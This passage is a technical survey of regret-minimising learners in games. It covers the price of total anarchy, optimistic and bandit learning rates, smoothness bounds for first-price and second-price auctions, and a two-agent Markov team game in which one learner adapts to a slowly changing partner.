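### The price of total anarchy

*Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) proved bounds of this kind for particular games before the general theorem existed. Its price of total anarchy compares the optimum with average welfare in the worst sequence of play in which all players have vanishing regret. Players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so this measure is never better than the price of anarchy. Blum and colleagues found that the two are equal in several classes of games. Regret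 minimisers obtain at least half of the optimum in valid utility games with nondecreasing welfare, and incur at most 5/2 times the minimum cost in affine congestion games. Roughgarden's theorem explains why these bounds are the same as those for equilibria, because a smoothness proof gives the bound in both classes.

The price of total anarchy and the price of anarchy can differ when the social objective is not a sum of the players' payoffs or costs. Blum and colleagues studied Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's parallel-links game, where the social cost is the load on the busiest link. With two links, both measures equal 3/2. With n links, the price of total anarchy is at least of order √n, while the price of anarchy is of order log n / log log n.

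This can happen, for example, with 100 players and 100 links, where each player's cost is the number of players on their link. In each round, ten players chosen at random share one random link, and the other 90 each have a link to themselves. A player's average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A player who always used the same link would meet 0.99 others there on average and pay 1.99, so nobody has regret. Yet the busiest link carries ten players in every round, while the optimum is one. Low regret does not prevent this crowding because each player is rarely in the crowd.

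Blum and colleagues also considered games with Byzantine players, who need not minimise regret and may behave in any way. In valid utility games with nondecreasing welfare, k regret minimisers still secure half of the optimum they could have reached alone, however many Byzantine players join. The proof repeats the diminishing-returns argument from the previous section with the Byzantine players' elements added to every set. Adding these elements cannot reduce welfare. In other games, Blum and colleagues note, Byzantine players can make both welfare and the regret minimisers' own payoffs arbitrarily bad.

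A welfare guarantee also holds for learners that can only approximate a best response. If each player's best fixed strategy would have earned at most β times what the player did earn, up to a vanishing error, then summing over players gives β W ≥ W(s⋆) − W on average. Average welfare is therefore at least 1/(1+β) of the optimum, which is the usual half for β = 1 and a third for β = 2.

### Optimistic learning

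No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T against arbitrary opponents. But when the opponents are also learners, their strategies change only gradually, so a player's payoffs in one round are a good guide to its payoffs in the next. An optimistic algorithm adds a prediction of the next payoffs to the record of past ones, and, as *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) explains, its regret shrinks as the prediction improves. The prediction is usually last round's payoffs, which makes Optimistic Hedge the same as Hedge with the most recent payoffs counted twice.

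Syrgkanis and colleagues worked out what this does for welfare. Let wᵢᵗ be the vector of probabilities with which player i chooses its strategies in round t. Let uᵢᵗ be the vector of expected payoffs that these strategies have against the other players' probabilities in that round. An algorithm has the RVU property (regret bounded by variation in utilities) if

Regᵢ(T) ≤ α + β Σₜ ‖uᵢᵗ − uᵢᵗ⁻¹‖² − γ Σₜ ‖wᵢᵗ − wᵢᵗ⁻¹‖²

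for some positive constants α, β and γ. The first norm is the largest change in any strategy's payoff, and the second is the total change in the player's probabilities. A player thus incurs regret when its payoffs change, but it gets a credit for changing its own strategy. Ordinary Hedge lacks this property, because its bound depends on the size of the payoffs and not on how much they change.

The credits pay for the changes, in three steps:

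1. Player i's payoffs change only because the others move, so ‖uᵢᵗ − uᵢᵗ⁻¹‖ is at most the sum of ‖wⱼᵗ − wⱼᵗ⁻¹‖ over the other players j.
2. Squaring this and adding up over all n players shows that the squared payoff changes total at most (n−1)² times the squared strategy changes.
3. Now add the n regret bounds together. If β(n−1)² ≤ γ, the credits cover all the payoff changes, and what remains is Σᵢ Regᵢ(T) ≤ nα.

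The right-hand side does not depend on T. Optimistic Hedge with learning rate η has α = (ln d)/η, β = η and γ = 1/(4η), so the condition holds for η = 1/(2(n−1)). The players' total regret is then at most 2n(n−1) ln d, so the error in the welfare bound shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

In the covering game, the total is 4 ln 2, or about 2.8, compared with 118 for two ordinary Hedge learners after 10,000 rounds. The Hedge bound guarantees average welfare of at least 0.999 after about 347,000 rounds, and the optimistic bound guarantees it after about 1,400.

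These are upper bounds, and the gap in actual welfare can be much smaller. Syrgkanis and colleagues simulated four bidders competing for four items, each worth 20 to every bidder, with whole-number bids from 1 to 20. Bidders using Optimistic Hedge had much lower regret and steadier bids than those using ordinary Hedge, whose bids followed a sawtooth pattern, but average welfare was about the same. Their explanation is that the welfare proof only uses regret against sᵢ⋆, and the two algorithms had similar regret against those strategies even though their regret against the best fixed strategy was very different.

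An optimistic player also needs a regret bound that holds when the others do not run a similar algorithm. Syrgkanis and colleagues have each player track the total squared change in its payoffs. Whenever this total passes a threshold, the player doubles the threshold and restarts, with a smaller learning rate if necessary. Its regret is then of order √T against any opponents, up to logarithmic factors. If everyone uses the modified algorithm, total regret grows only like n³ log T.

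### The regret of each player

Total regret can be constant even when individual players' regret is not. A player who adapts can earn more than any fixed strategy would have, so regret can be negative, and one player's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. This doesn't affect the welfare bound, which depends only on the total, but play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria only if every player's regret is small.

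Syrgkanis and colleagues bounded individual regret by limiting how much each player's strategy changes per round. With learning rate η, no strategy moves by more than 2η per round, so changes in payoffs add at most 4η³(n−1)²T to a player's regret. The regret bound also includes the term α = (ln d)/η, which grows as η shrinks. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives a regret bound of order T^(1/4).

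Later work improved this rate. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich showed in 2021 that Optimistic Hedge has regret of order log⁴ T, and Farina and colleagues reached log T with another algorithm in 2022. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) kept log T and reduced the dependence on the number of strategies, using a learning rate that makes players more cautious when their regret becomes too negative. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, August 2026) removed the dependence on T. A few weeks later, *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently obtained a constant with a much smaller power of n.

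| Result | Regret of each player, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | √n · log d · T^(1/4) |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | n · log d · log⁴ T |
| Farina and colleagues, 2022 | n · d · log T |
| Soleymani and colleagues, 2025 | n · log² d · log T |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | n²¹ · log⁴ d |
| Abbadi and colleagues, September 2026 | n³ · log² d |

The two 2026 algorithms share two ideas. The first, which Farina and colleagues introduced, removes negative regret from the analysis by adding to each player's problem an artificial option whose payoff always equals the player's own. The best option in hindsight then never has a lower payoff than the player actually received, so one player's regret cannot cancel another's.

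The second idea is a better prediction. Ordinary optimism predicts that payoffs will stay the same, so its error is the change from one round to the next. For a game with n players, Abbadi and colleagues extrapolate from several earlier rounds, so the error is a difference of order n+1, obtained by taking the change between rounds n+1 times in succession. Strategies and payoffs change in response to each other. Each time the proof expands one of these changes, the resulting terms are either small enough to control or involve a player who had not yet appeared. There are only n players, so the expansion must stop after n steps. Taking differences this often could magnify fluctuations by a factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹, so both algorithms dampen them by discounting older rounds.

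These constants are large. For two players with two strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula of Abbadi and colleagues bounds each player's regret by about 11,700. A Hedge learner's guarantee of √(T ln 2 / 2) exceeds this only after about 395 million rounds. For welfare, the 2015 result is still stronger, because its bound on total regret grows like n² log d, while adding up the new individual bounds gives n⁴ log² d. The advance in the 2026 results is that play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria at rate 1/T in every finite game.

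*Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the known bound on the sum of regrets cannot be improved for Optimistic Hedge, even in its leading constant.

All the rates in the table assume that every player runs the prescribed algorithm and, after each round, learns the expected payoff of each of its strategies. An independent learner, however, observes only the reward of the action it took. Abbadi and colleagues note that without full payoff information, standard lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases.

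### Approximate regret and weaker feedback

Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, obtained fast rates from less information by accepting a slightly worse welfare ratio. They work with costs between 0 and 1, so ratios are at least 1 in what follows. An algorithm has low approximate regret if, for every fixed strategy,

(1 − ε) × (the learner's total cost) ≤ (the fixed strategy's total cost) + A/ε,

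where A depends on the number of strategies and perhaps on T. Ordinary Hedge satisfies this with A = ln d for any chosen ε > 0, provided that the learning rate suits it.

Putting sᵢ⋆ in place of the fixed strategy and summing over players and rounds gives

(1 − ε) Σₜ C(sᵗ) ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢᵗ) + nA/ε ≤ λT C(s⋆) + μ Σₜ C(sᵗ) + nA/ε,

so the average cost is at most

λ/(1−μ−ε) × C(s⋆) + nA / (ε(1−μ−ε)T).

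When players randomise, this holds for expected costs. In affine congestion games, where λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, setting ε = 0.01 raises the ratio from 2.5 to about 2.54 and gives an error term of about 152 n ln d / T. Setting ε = 0.1 raises the ratio to about 2.94 but reduces the error term to about 18 n ln d / T.

Unlike in the optimistic case, the 1/T rate here describes convergence to a ratio slightly worse than λ/(1−μ), for any fixed ε. Getting the exact ratio requires shrinking ε as T grows, and if each player's cost stays above some positive level, the best choice of ε again gives an error of order 1/√T. Low approximate regret therefore shows that ordinary algorithms quickly get close to the smoothness bound, but not that they reach it quickly. Syrgkanis and colleagues had already proved a rate of n log d / T for Hedge in cost games, but with a ratio 1 + 1/μ times as large, which is 10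 instead of 2.5 in affine congestion games.

The main gain from Foster and colleagues' analysis is that players need to observe only the costs each strategy would have had against the actions the others actually took. In the 2015 analysis, each player learns its expected costs against the others' mixed strategies, which could take time exponential in the number of players to compute even if it knew those strategies. In Foster and colleagues' example, two players each choose one of two bins, and a player's cost is the number of players in its bin. If both start with equal probabilities and learn from expected costs, the bins always have the same expected cost and neither player ever changes its strategy. If they learn from actual costs, the better bin changes at random from round to round. The payoff changes in the RVU bound then no longer shrink as the strategies settle, so the argument for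 the fast rate fails.

Bandit feedback is weaker still, because each player observes only the cost of the action it took. Foster and colleagues found that the most common bandit algorithm, Exp3, does not seem to have low approximate regret, so they designed another. After each round, it estimates the cost of the chosen action as the observed cost divided by the probability of choosing that action, and the cost of every other action as zero. These estimates are right on average, but they become huge when the chosen action had a tiny probability. The algorithm limits this problem with a log barrier, which is a penalty on small probabilities. If all players use the algorithm, the welfare bound above holds in expectation with A of order d log T.

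This result comes closest to an independent learner's situation, and the missing information introduces the factor d into the bound. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, ln d is 2.3, while d ln(T/d) is 69. In a Markov game, d would be the number of policies, so a bound proportional to d is useless unless the algorithm uses the structure of the states.

### Changing populations

So far, the same players have stayed in the game throughout. Foster and colleagues also consider a model, introduced shortly before by Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in which each player leaves with probability p in every round and a newcomer with different costs and strategies takes their place. The optimal outcome now changes over time, so low regret against one fixed strategy guarantees little about welfare. Each player needs low regret against a sequence of strategies that changes occasionally, and each change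 adds another A/ε term.

The optimum itself could change for everyone whenever one player leaves. The theorem therefore compares the learners with a more stable sequence of outcomes whose cost is always within a factor ρ of the current optimum. If K is the expected total number of strategy changes in this sequence, the average cost is at most

λρ/(1−μ−ε) × (the average optimum) + (n + K)A / (ε(1−μ−ε)T).

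Suppose each replacement changes the strategies of κ players in the stable sequence on average. Then K = pnTκ, and the error does not vanish as T grows. It stays small relative to the optimum if

p ≤ ε²c / (κ log(dT)),

where c is a lower bound on the average cost per player. The earlier condition had c² in place of c, so the new one allows ten times as much turnover when c = 0.1. For c = 0.5, ε = 0.1, κ = 2, ten strategies and 10,000 rounds, it allows one replacement per player about every 4,600 rounds. With 100 players, someone may leave about every 46 rounds.

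A small change to Hedge meets the requirement. Noisy Hedge adds uniform randomness of order 1/T to the usual probabilities. This keeps every strategy's probability above a small floor, so a player can return quickly to a strategy that used to be bad.

### Average welfare and the last round

Training in reinforcement learning usually ends with one final policy per agent. The extension theorem bounds average welfare over all rounds, so it does not cover the welfare of those final policies. The single-round bound allows welfare to fall below λ/(1+μ) of the optimum whenever the players' gains from switching to their parts of s⋆ would have summed to more than zero. Low regret permits such rounds as long as other rounds offset those gains.

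In the earlier coordination table, both players earn 3 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and nothing otherwise. Suppose they cycle through six rounds: (A, A), then (B, B) three times, then (A, B), then (B, A). Each player earns 6 per cycle. Always playing A would also have earned 6, and always playing B would have earned 4, so neither player has any regret at the end of a cycle, even though welfare in its last round is zero.

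Averaging the policies does not solve the problem if each agent does it alone. Suppose two agents alternate between (A, A) and (B, B). They have negative regret and an average welfare of 4. If each agent then independently plays its own average strategy, choosing A or B with equal probability, they no longer coordinate, and expected welfare falls to 2. To preserve the average welfare, the agents would need a shared source of randomness to pick the same past round and replay their strategies from it.

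Playing longer does not necessarily bring the players to an equilibrium either, since they can cycle forever without regret, as in the six-resource example. Blum and colleagues describe a similar cycle in which sellers rotate through the available locations. No round is a Nash equilibrium, because in each round one seller would do better elsewhere.

Convergence needs additional structure. In road traffic models where each driver is negligibly small, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that regret minimisers approach equilibrium, meaning that on most days drivers' average travel time is close to that of the fastest available routes. How quickly this happens depends on the drivers' regret and on how steeply delays rise with traffic. For general games, Syrgkanis and colleagues observed that optimistic algorithms often stabilise where ordinary Hedge does not, but left a precise account to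 future work.

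## Auctions as smooth mechanisms

In the auctions that Syrgkanis and colleagues simulated, bidders pay for the items they win. These payments affect what bidders do, but they cancel out of welfare because the seller receives the money. If a bidder with value v wins an item at price p, its payoff is v − p and the seller's revenue is p, so welfare is v.

The smoothness inequality for games is poorly suited to auctions. In a first-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose bidder 1 has value 1 and bids 0, while bidder 2 has value 0.01 and bids 1. Bidder 1 cannot profit with any bid, and bidder 2 can earn at most 0.01. The inequality then requires 0.01 ≥ λ − 0.01μ, so λ/(1+μ) is at most 0.01. Yet this outcome is far from an equilibrium, because bidder 2 is losing 0.99. Only the high price keeps bidder 1 out, and the welfare term in the inequality does not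 reflect that price.

Bidders also rarely know one another's values. The best allocation depends on everyone's values, so a bidder may not know its part of the optimum.

### The definition and its bound

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, replaced current welfare in the inequality with revenue. A mechanism is a rule that turns the bidders' actions into an allocation and payments. It is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all values v and all actions a, each bidder i has an action aᵢ⋆, possibly random, such that

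Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ⋆, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ OPT(v) − μ R(a).

Here OPT(v) is the largest possible welfare and R(a) is the revenue. The action aᵢ⋆ may depend on everyone's values and on bidder i's own current action, but not on the other bidders' actions.

When μ = 1, this definition matches the earlier one if we count the seller as an extra player who earns the revenue and makes no choices. Moving R(a) to the left-hand side gives the inequality for a (λ, 0)-smooth game. In the example above, the revenue is 1, so the inequality no longer rules out a large λ.

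At an equilibrium, no bidder gains by switching to aᵢ⋆, so

W(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(a) + R(a) ≥ λ OPT(v) + (1 − μ) R(a).

If μ ≤ 1, the last term is not negative, so welfare is at least λ OPT(v). If μ > 1, the proof uses the bidders' option to stay out of the auction. Because of this option, they pay no more in total at an equilibrium than the value they receive, so R(a) ≤ W(a) and μ W(a) ≥ λ OPT(v). In both cases, welfare is at least λ/max(1, μ) times the optimum.

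### The first-price auction

Let v be the highest value and p the price at the current bids. Suppose the bidder with value v switches to a bid of v/2. If it wins, it earns v/2. If it loses, it earns 0, but another bidder bid at least v/2, so p ≥ v/2. In either case, its payoff is at least v/2 − p. The other bidders switch to 0, which cannot lose them money. The auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, and every equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare.

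A fixed bid of v/2 does better than the inequality needs at some prices. If the highest rival bid is just below v/2, the bidder earns v/2, although the inequality asks for almost nothing there. Syrgkanis and Tardos remove this slack with a random bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, drawn with density 1/(v − x). A winning bid of x earns v − x, which cancels the density. Against a highest rival bid of q within this range, the expected payoff is

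∫ (v − x) × 1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − q,

where the integral runs from q to (1 − 1/e)v. If q is higher, the bidder earns 0, which is more than the formula requires. Since q ≤ p, the auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, and the bound rises from 50% to about 63%.

The same method works for all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids. These auctions have no pure equilibria, but we can prove that they are (1/2, 1)-smooth by considering a deviation in which a bidder with value v bids uniformly at random between 0 and v.

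Because none of these switches depends on the bidder's own current bid, the extension theorem from the previous section applies, and no-regret bidders in first-price auctions achieve at least 63% of the optimal welfare on average. Foster and colleagues proved a slightly weaker bound for auctions whose bidders change over time.

### Simultaneous and sequential auctions

Several sellers may run (λ, μ)-smooth auctions at the same time without coordinating. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that the whole market is then also (λ, μ)-smooth if each bidder's valuation is fractionally subadditive across auctions, meaning that it is the maximum of several additive valuations, each of which adds up a value per item. Valuations are fractionally subadditive when a bidder wants only one item or when extra items bring diminishing returns.

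The proof fixes an optimal allocation and chooses for each bidder an additive valuation that equals the bidder's true value for the bundle it receives in that allocation. By definition, this valuation never overstates the value of any other bundle. In each auction, the bidder then deviates as in the smoothness proof, treating the additive valuation as its true one. Summing the inequalities across auctions gives the inequality for the market.

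The resulting bound of 1 − 1/e for simultaneous first-price auctions is tight. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives an example with two bidders and two items. Each bidder wants one item, values either at 1, and may bid on only one. In equilibrium, each picks an item at random and bids a random amount of at most 1/2. Half of the time they pick the same item and the other item goes unsold, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With n bidders and n items, the share of optimal welfare achieved falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

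The guarantee fails when valuations have complements. A bidder who wants a left shoe and a right shoe risks paying for one and losing the other. Roughgarden and colleagues report that simultaneous first-price auctions can then have equilibria with less than 1% of the optimal welfare. Switching to another simple auction would not help, because no auction guarantees a constant share of the optimum at all approximate equilibria if the number of bids per bidder grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of items. Bidders could find an approximate equilibrium of such an auction with relatively little communication, but getting close to the optimum with arbitrary valuations requires an exponential amount.

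Auctions held one after another are harder to analyse, because changing a bid in one auction can change prices in later ones. Syrgkanis and Tardos cover the case where a bidder's value is that of the best single outcome it obtains. If each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth, the sequence is (λ, μ+1)-smooth, which guarantees at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the optimal welfare for first-price auctions. In the proof, each bidder bids as usual until the auction for the item it receives in the optimal allocation, then switches to a different bid. It may already have paid for other items, and these payments add the 1 to μ.

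This switch depends on what the bidder was already doing, so the bound covers correlated equilibria but not coarse correlated ones. Learners therefore need low internal regret, not just low regret against fixed strategies. Low internal regret means that they would have gained little by replacing any one strategy with another every time they used the first.

Even ordinary regret can be hard to keep low when there are many items. With ten bids per item and 20 simultaneous auctions, a bidder has 10²⁰ strategies. According to Roughgarden and colleagues, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees vanishing regret in such auctions. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis also proposed a weaker condition called no-envy learning, which requires a bidder to do only as well as if it had bought the best fixed bundle at average prices. Efficient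 algorithms can satisfy this condition, and most smoothness bounds still hold under it.

### Private values

When values are private, a bidder's strategy is a function from its own value to a bid. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each bidder's bid maximises its expected payoff given its own value and the distribution of the others' values.

For a single first-price auction, the proof barely changes. Every bidder can consider bidding half of its own value, which doesn't require knowing who has the highest value. The bidder with the highest value then earns at least v/2 − p, as before, and nobody else loses money. The argument and its randomised version also work when the values are correlated, so the bound of 1 − 1/e holds in that case too.

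With several items, the right switch depends on the other bidders' values, which the bidder does not know, because those values determine which item the bidder should get. If values are independent, Syrgkanis and Tardos solve this by sampling. The bidder draws imaginary values for its rivals from the known distributions and makes the switch that would be right for those values. The rivals' real bids are independent of this draw. Since the smoothness inequality holds for every combination of values and bids, it also holds on average when values and bids come from separate draws. The bound λ/max(1, μ) therefore applies to Bayes–Nash equilibria without any stronger assumption on the mechanism. Real bidders need not sample, because the proof only requires that they would not gain by doing so.

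Roughgarden and colleagues note that when values are correlated rather than independent, some smooth auctions for many items have equilibria whose welfare, as a share of the optimum, tends to zero as the market grows.

Learning bidders' values can also change from round to round. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) cites Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, who proved that, with independent private values, no-regret bidders approach a set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria, in which a deviation may depend on the bidder's own value. The welfare bound for smooth mechanisms extends to these equilibria.

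### Second-price auctions and overbidding

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, but some equilibria still have very low welfare. Suppose bidder 1 has value 1 and bids 0, while bidder 2 has value 0.01 and bids 1. Bidder 2 wins and pays nothing, and bidder 1 would have to pay 1 to outbid it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so these bids are an equilibrium with 1% of the optimal welfare, and two learners who repeat them forever have no regret.

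The revenue here is zero, so the smoothness inequality fails for any useful λ. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore subtract another term, μ₂ times the bidders' willingness to pay, which is the most each could have been charged for what it won, given its bid. In a second-price auction this is the winning bid. If bidders do not overbid, meaning that their willingness to pay on average does not exceed the value they receive, welfare is at least λ/(μ₂ + max(1, μ)) of the optimum. For second-price auctions λ = 1, μ = 0 and μ₂ = 1, so the bound is 1/2.

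This bound is too pessimistic for a single item. *Corruption in Auctions* (2021) shows that without overbidding, even the coarse correlated equilibria of a single second-price auction are fully efficient. But the bound is tight with two simultaneous auctions. Suppose bidder 1 values item A at 2 and item B at 1, bidder 2 has the opposite values, and each wants only one item. If each bids 1 on the item it values less and 0 on the other, each wins its less valued item for free and earns 1. Winning the other item would cost 1 and also leave a payoff of 1, so neither gains by switching. Neither bidder overbids, and welfare is 2 out of a possible 4.

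It is less clear whether learners will avoid overbidding. Overbidding is a dominated strategy in a single second-price auction, but Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that it is not always dominated when bidders face several.

### Exact answers for one item

For a single first-price auction, researchers have found most of the exact worst cases, which show how loose the bound of 1 − 1/e is. The table shows the worst-case welfare as a share of the optimum, with overbidding allowed.

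| Equilibrium | Known values | Independent private values | Correlated private values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or Bayes–Nash | 1 | 0.865 | 0.632 |
| Correlated | 1 | between 0.632 and 0.865 | 0.632 |
| Coarse correlated | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) proved in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that every correlated equilibrium is fully efficient when values are known. If the price were sometimes below the second-highest value, one of the top two bidders could gain by raising its low bids slightly. The price is therefore always at least the second-highest value, and the highest-value bidder then outbids everyone else.

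Coarse correlated equilibria allow no such response to a low recommended bid. Suppose bidder 1 has value 1, bidder 2 has value 0, and both always bid the same random amount x. The probability that x is at most y is 1/(e(1 − y)), for y from 0 to 1 − 1/e. With probability 1/e both bid 0 and bidder 2 wins the tie. Otherwise bidder 1 wins. Bidder 1 earns 1/e on average. If bidder 1 instead committed to a fixed bid y above 0 in this range, it would win with probability 1/(e(1 − y)) and earn 1 − y when it won, which again averages 1/e. So neither bidder gains by committing to a fixed bid. Welfare is 1 − 1/e, compared with an optimum of 1, so no proof that covers all coarse correlated equilibria can guarantee a larger fraction of the optimal welfare.

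Bidder 2 overbids in this example. Feldman and colleagues proved that if nobody bids above their value, the worst case improves to about 0.814, and that this bound is also tight.

Private values cause inefficiency even without correlation between bids. For example, suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2's value is uniform between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 randomises over bids between 1/2 and 3/4. When bidder 2's value is 3/4, it bids 2/3 and wins about 55% of the time, although bidder 1 values the item more.

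*First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) established the exact worst-case ratio of equilibrium welfare to optimal welfare for Bayes–Nash equilibria with independent values. The ratio is 1 − 1/e², or about 0.865, so at most 13.5% of the optimal welfare is lost, whereas the smoothness bound allows a loss of 36.8%. An earlier extension of the smoothness method had reached only 0.743. Jin and Lu instead searched for the worst equilibrium directly. If G(b) is the probability that all rivals bid below b, a bidder with value v chooses b to maximise (v − b)G(b), which gives v = b + G(b)/G′(b). The bid distributions therefore determine the values, so Jin and Lu could search over bid distributions without solving for equilibria. In the worst case, one bidder has value 1 and faces a crowd of low-value bidders. Each low-value bidder has a negligible chance of winning, but the crowd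 is large enough that one of them sometimes outbids the high-value bidder.

Choosing a better Bayes–Nash equilibrium would not improve this guarantee. In *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, Jin and Lu (2022) changed the worst-case auction slightly so that the bad equilibrium became the only one. The price of stability is therefore also 1 − 1/e². By contrast, fully efficient correlated and coarse correlated equilibria always exist.

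For learners, the ratio that applies depends on whether their bids are correlated. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) proves that in auctions with independent values, welfare cannot stay a fixed amount below Jin and Lu's bound as regret goes to zero. The proof takes a sequence of auctions with ever smaller regret and shows that its limit corresponds to an exact equilibrium. The result cannot extend to arbitrary no-regret play averaged over rounds, because learners' bids can become correlated through their shared history. The coarse equilibrium example above has no regret but achieves only 63% of the optimal welfare.

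Some common algorithms would not settle on that example, however. Mean-based learners, such as Hedge, rarely choose a bid whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another bid. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) builds on Kolumbus and Nisan's result that if the play of two such learners with fixed values converges, it converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium without dominated bids. Bidder 2's positive bids in the example are dominated because they lose money whenever they win. But the result assumes convergence, which low regret alone does not guarantee.

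## One learning agent with a slowly changing partner

The smoothness bounds so far concern games without states. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) adapts them to a two-agent team game in which the designer controls only one agent. Its examples are AI systems that work with people, such as an autopilot whose driver needs time to get used to it. Agent 1 is the learner. The partner may also be learning, or making mistakes, as long as the partner's behaviour changes slowly.

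The agents play T episodes of H steps, and at each step both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Before each episode, each agent commits to a policy without knowing the other's choice. Agent 1 has far more information than an independent learner:

- It knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.
- After each episode, it sees the partner's whole policy. Radanovic and colleagues justify this by supposing that episodes are long enough to reveal it.
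- It knows how quickly the partner's policy can change, which it needs for tuning the algorithm.

### A smoothness condition with one switch

Let η(π₁, π₂) be the average reward per step if agent 1 followed π₁ and the partner followed π₂ forever. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if some optimal pair of policies (π₁⋆, π₂⋆) satisfies

η(π₁⋆, π₂) ≥ λ η⋆ − μ η(π₁, π₂) for all π₁ and π₂,

where η⋆ = η(π₁⋆, π₂⋆) is the highest possible average reward. The one-shot definition adds up a switch by every player. Here only agent 1 switches, because the proof cannot rely on the partner having low regret.

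If π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ are the policies in episode t, agent 1's regret is

R(T) = max over π₁ of Σₜ [η(π₁, π₂ᵗ) − η(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ)].

The welfare bound then follows much as it did for one-shot games:

Σₜ η(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) ≥ Σₜ η(π₁⋆, π₂ᵗ) − R(T) ≥ λT η⋆ − μ Σₜ η(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) − R(T).

The average of η(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) is therefore at least

λ/(1+μ) × η⋆ − R(T)/((1+μ)T).

Real episodes are finite, so their average reward differs from η. To bound the difference, Radanovic and colleagues assume that the process forgets where it started. For any fixed pair of policies, the distance between two distributions over states shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−1/ω) per step, where ω is called the mixing time. An episode's average reward is then within 2/(H(1 − e^(−1/ω))) of η. This error enters once for the agents' reward and once for the optimum, so the full bound subtracts a further

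2(1 + λ/(1+μ)) / (H(1 − e^(−1/ω))).

With a mixing time of 10, episodes of 1,000 steps and a guaranteed share of 1/2, this correction is about 0.03.

### What agent 1 can secure without learning

The smoothness condition must hold for every π₁, including π₁⋆ itself. Substituting π₁⋆ for π₁ gives

η(π₁⋆, π₂) ≥ λ η⋆ − μ η(π₁⋆, π₂), and therefore η(π₁⋆, π₂) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × η⋆.

So if agent 1 plays π₁⋆ in every episode, the full smoothness bound holds against any partner, even one that changes abruptly or tries to do harm. Agent 1 needs no learning algorithm, and the bound holds from the first episode because it has no regret term.

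Conversely, if π₁⋆ earns at least a fraction c of the optimal value against every partner, the game is (c, 0)-smooth. This version of smoothness therefore measures how well agent 1's part of the optimal joint policy does against the worst possible partner, and a positive μ never improves the bound.

That standard is demanding. In the earlier coordination table, treated as a process with one state, (A, A) is optimal, but an agent that plays A against a partner that always plays B earns nothing, so the bound is zero. The one-shot definition also includes the partner's switch to A, and gives a bound of 1/5 with λ = 1/2 and μ = 3/2.

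Agent 1 can compute an optimal pair in advance because it knows the model. As Garrido-Merchán notes, planning for a team that observes the full state is a single-agent problem over joint actions. But if there are several optimal pairs, the choice between them matters. Suppose (A, A) and (B, B) each give a reward of 3, (A, B) gives 1 and (B, A) gives 0, with agent 1's action listed first. By playing A, agent 1 guarantees at least a third of the optimal reward whatever its partner does, whereas playing B could yield nothing.

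Learning can improve on this worst-case guarantee when the partner is not the worst possible one. If the partner always plays B in the coordination table, a no-regret learner soon plays B as well and earns 1 per step, while an agent committed to A earns nothing. In general, a no-regret learner does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, which may earn much more than π₁⋆.

However, a partner that responds to agent 1 can reverse this comparison. Suppose the partner copies agent 1's action from the previous episode. If both start at B and agent 1 stays there, the partner keeps playing B, agent 1 has no regret, and both earn 1 per episode. If agent 1 had always played A, the partner would have followed, and both would have earned 3 per episode from the second episode on. Ordinary regret does not capture this loss because it holds the partner's past policies fixed. *Learning in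 Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies policy regret, which accounts for how the other player would have responded to a different policy.

### How the parameters depend on the partner's influence

Radanovic and colleagues relate λ and μ to how strongly the partner affects the transitions. The partner's influence I₂ is the largest change in the next-state probabilities per unit of change in its policy, and it lies between 0 and 1. Each change is the sum of absolute differences in probability, taken in the state where that sum is largest. Δ₂ is the greatest distance between any two of the partner's policies, measured the same way, and is at most 2.

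If rewards depend only on the state, replacing π₂⋆ with another policy changes the average reward by at most I₂Δ₂/(1 − e^(−1/ω)). Agent 1 therefore secures at least a share

1 − I₂Δ₂ / ((1 − e^(−1/ω)) η⋆)

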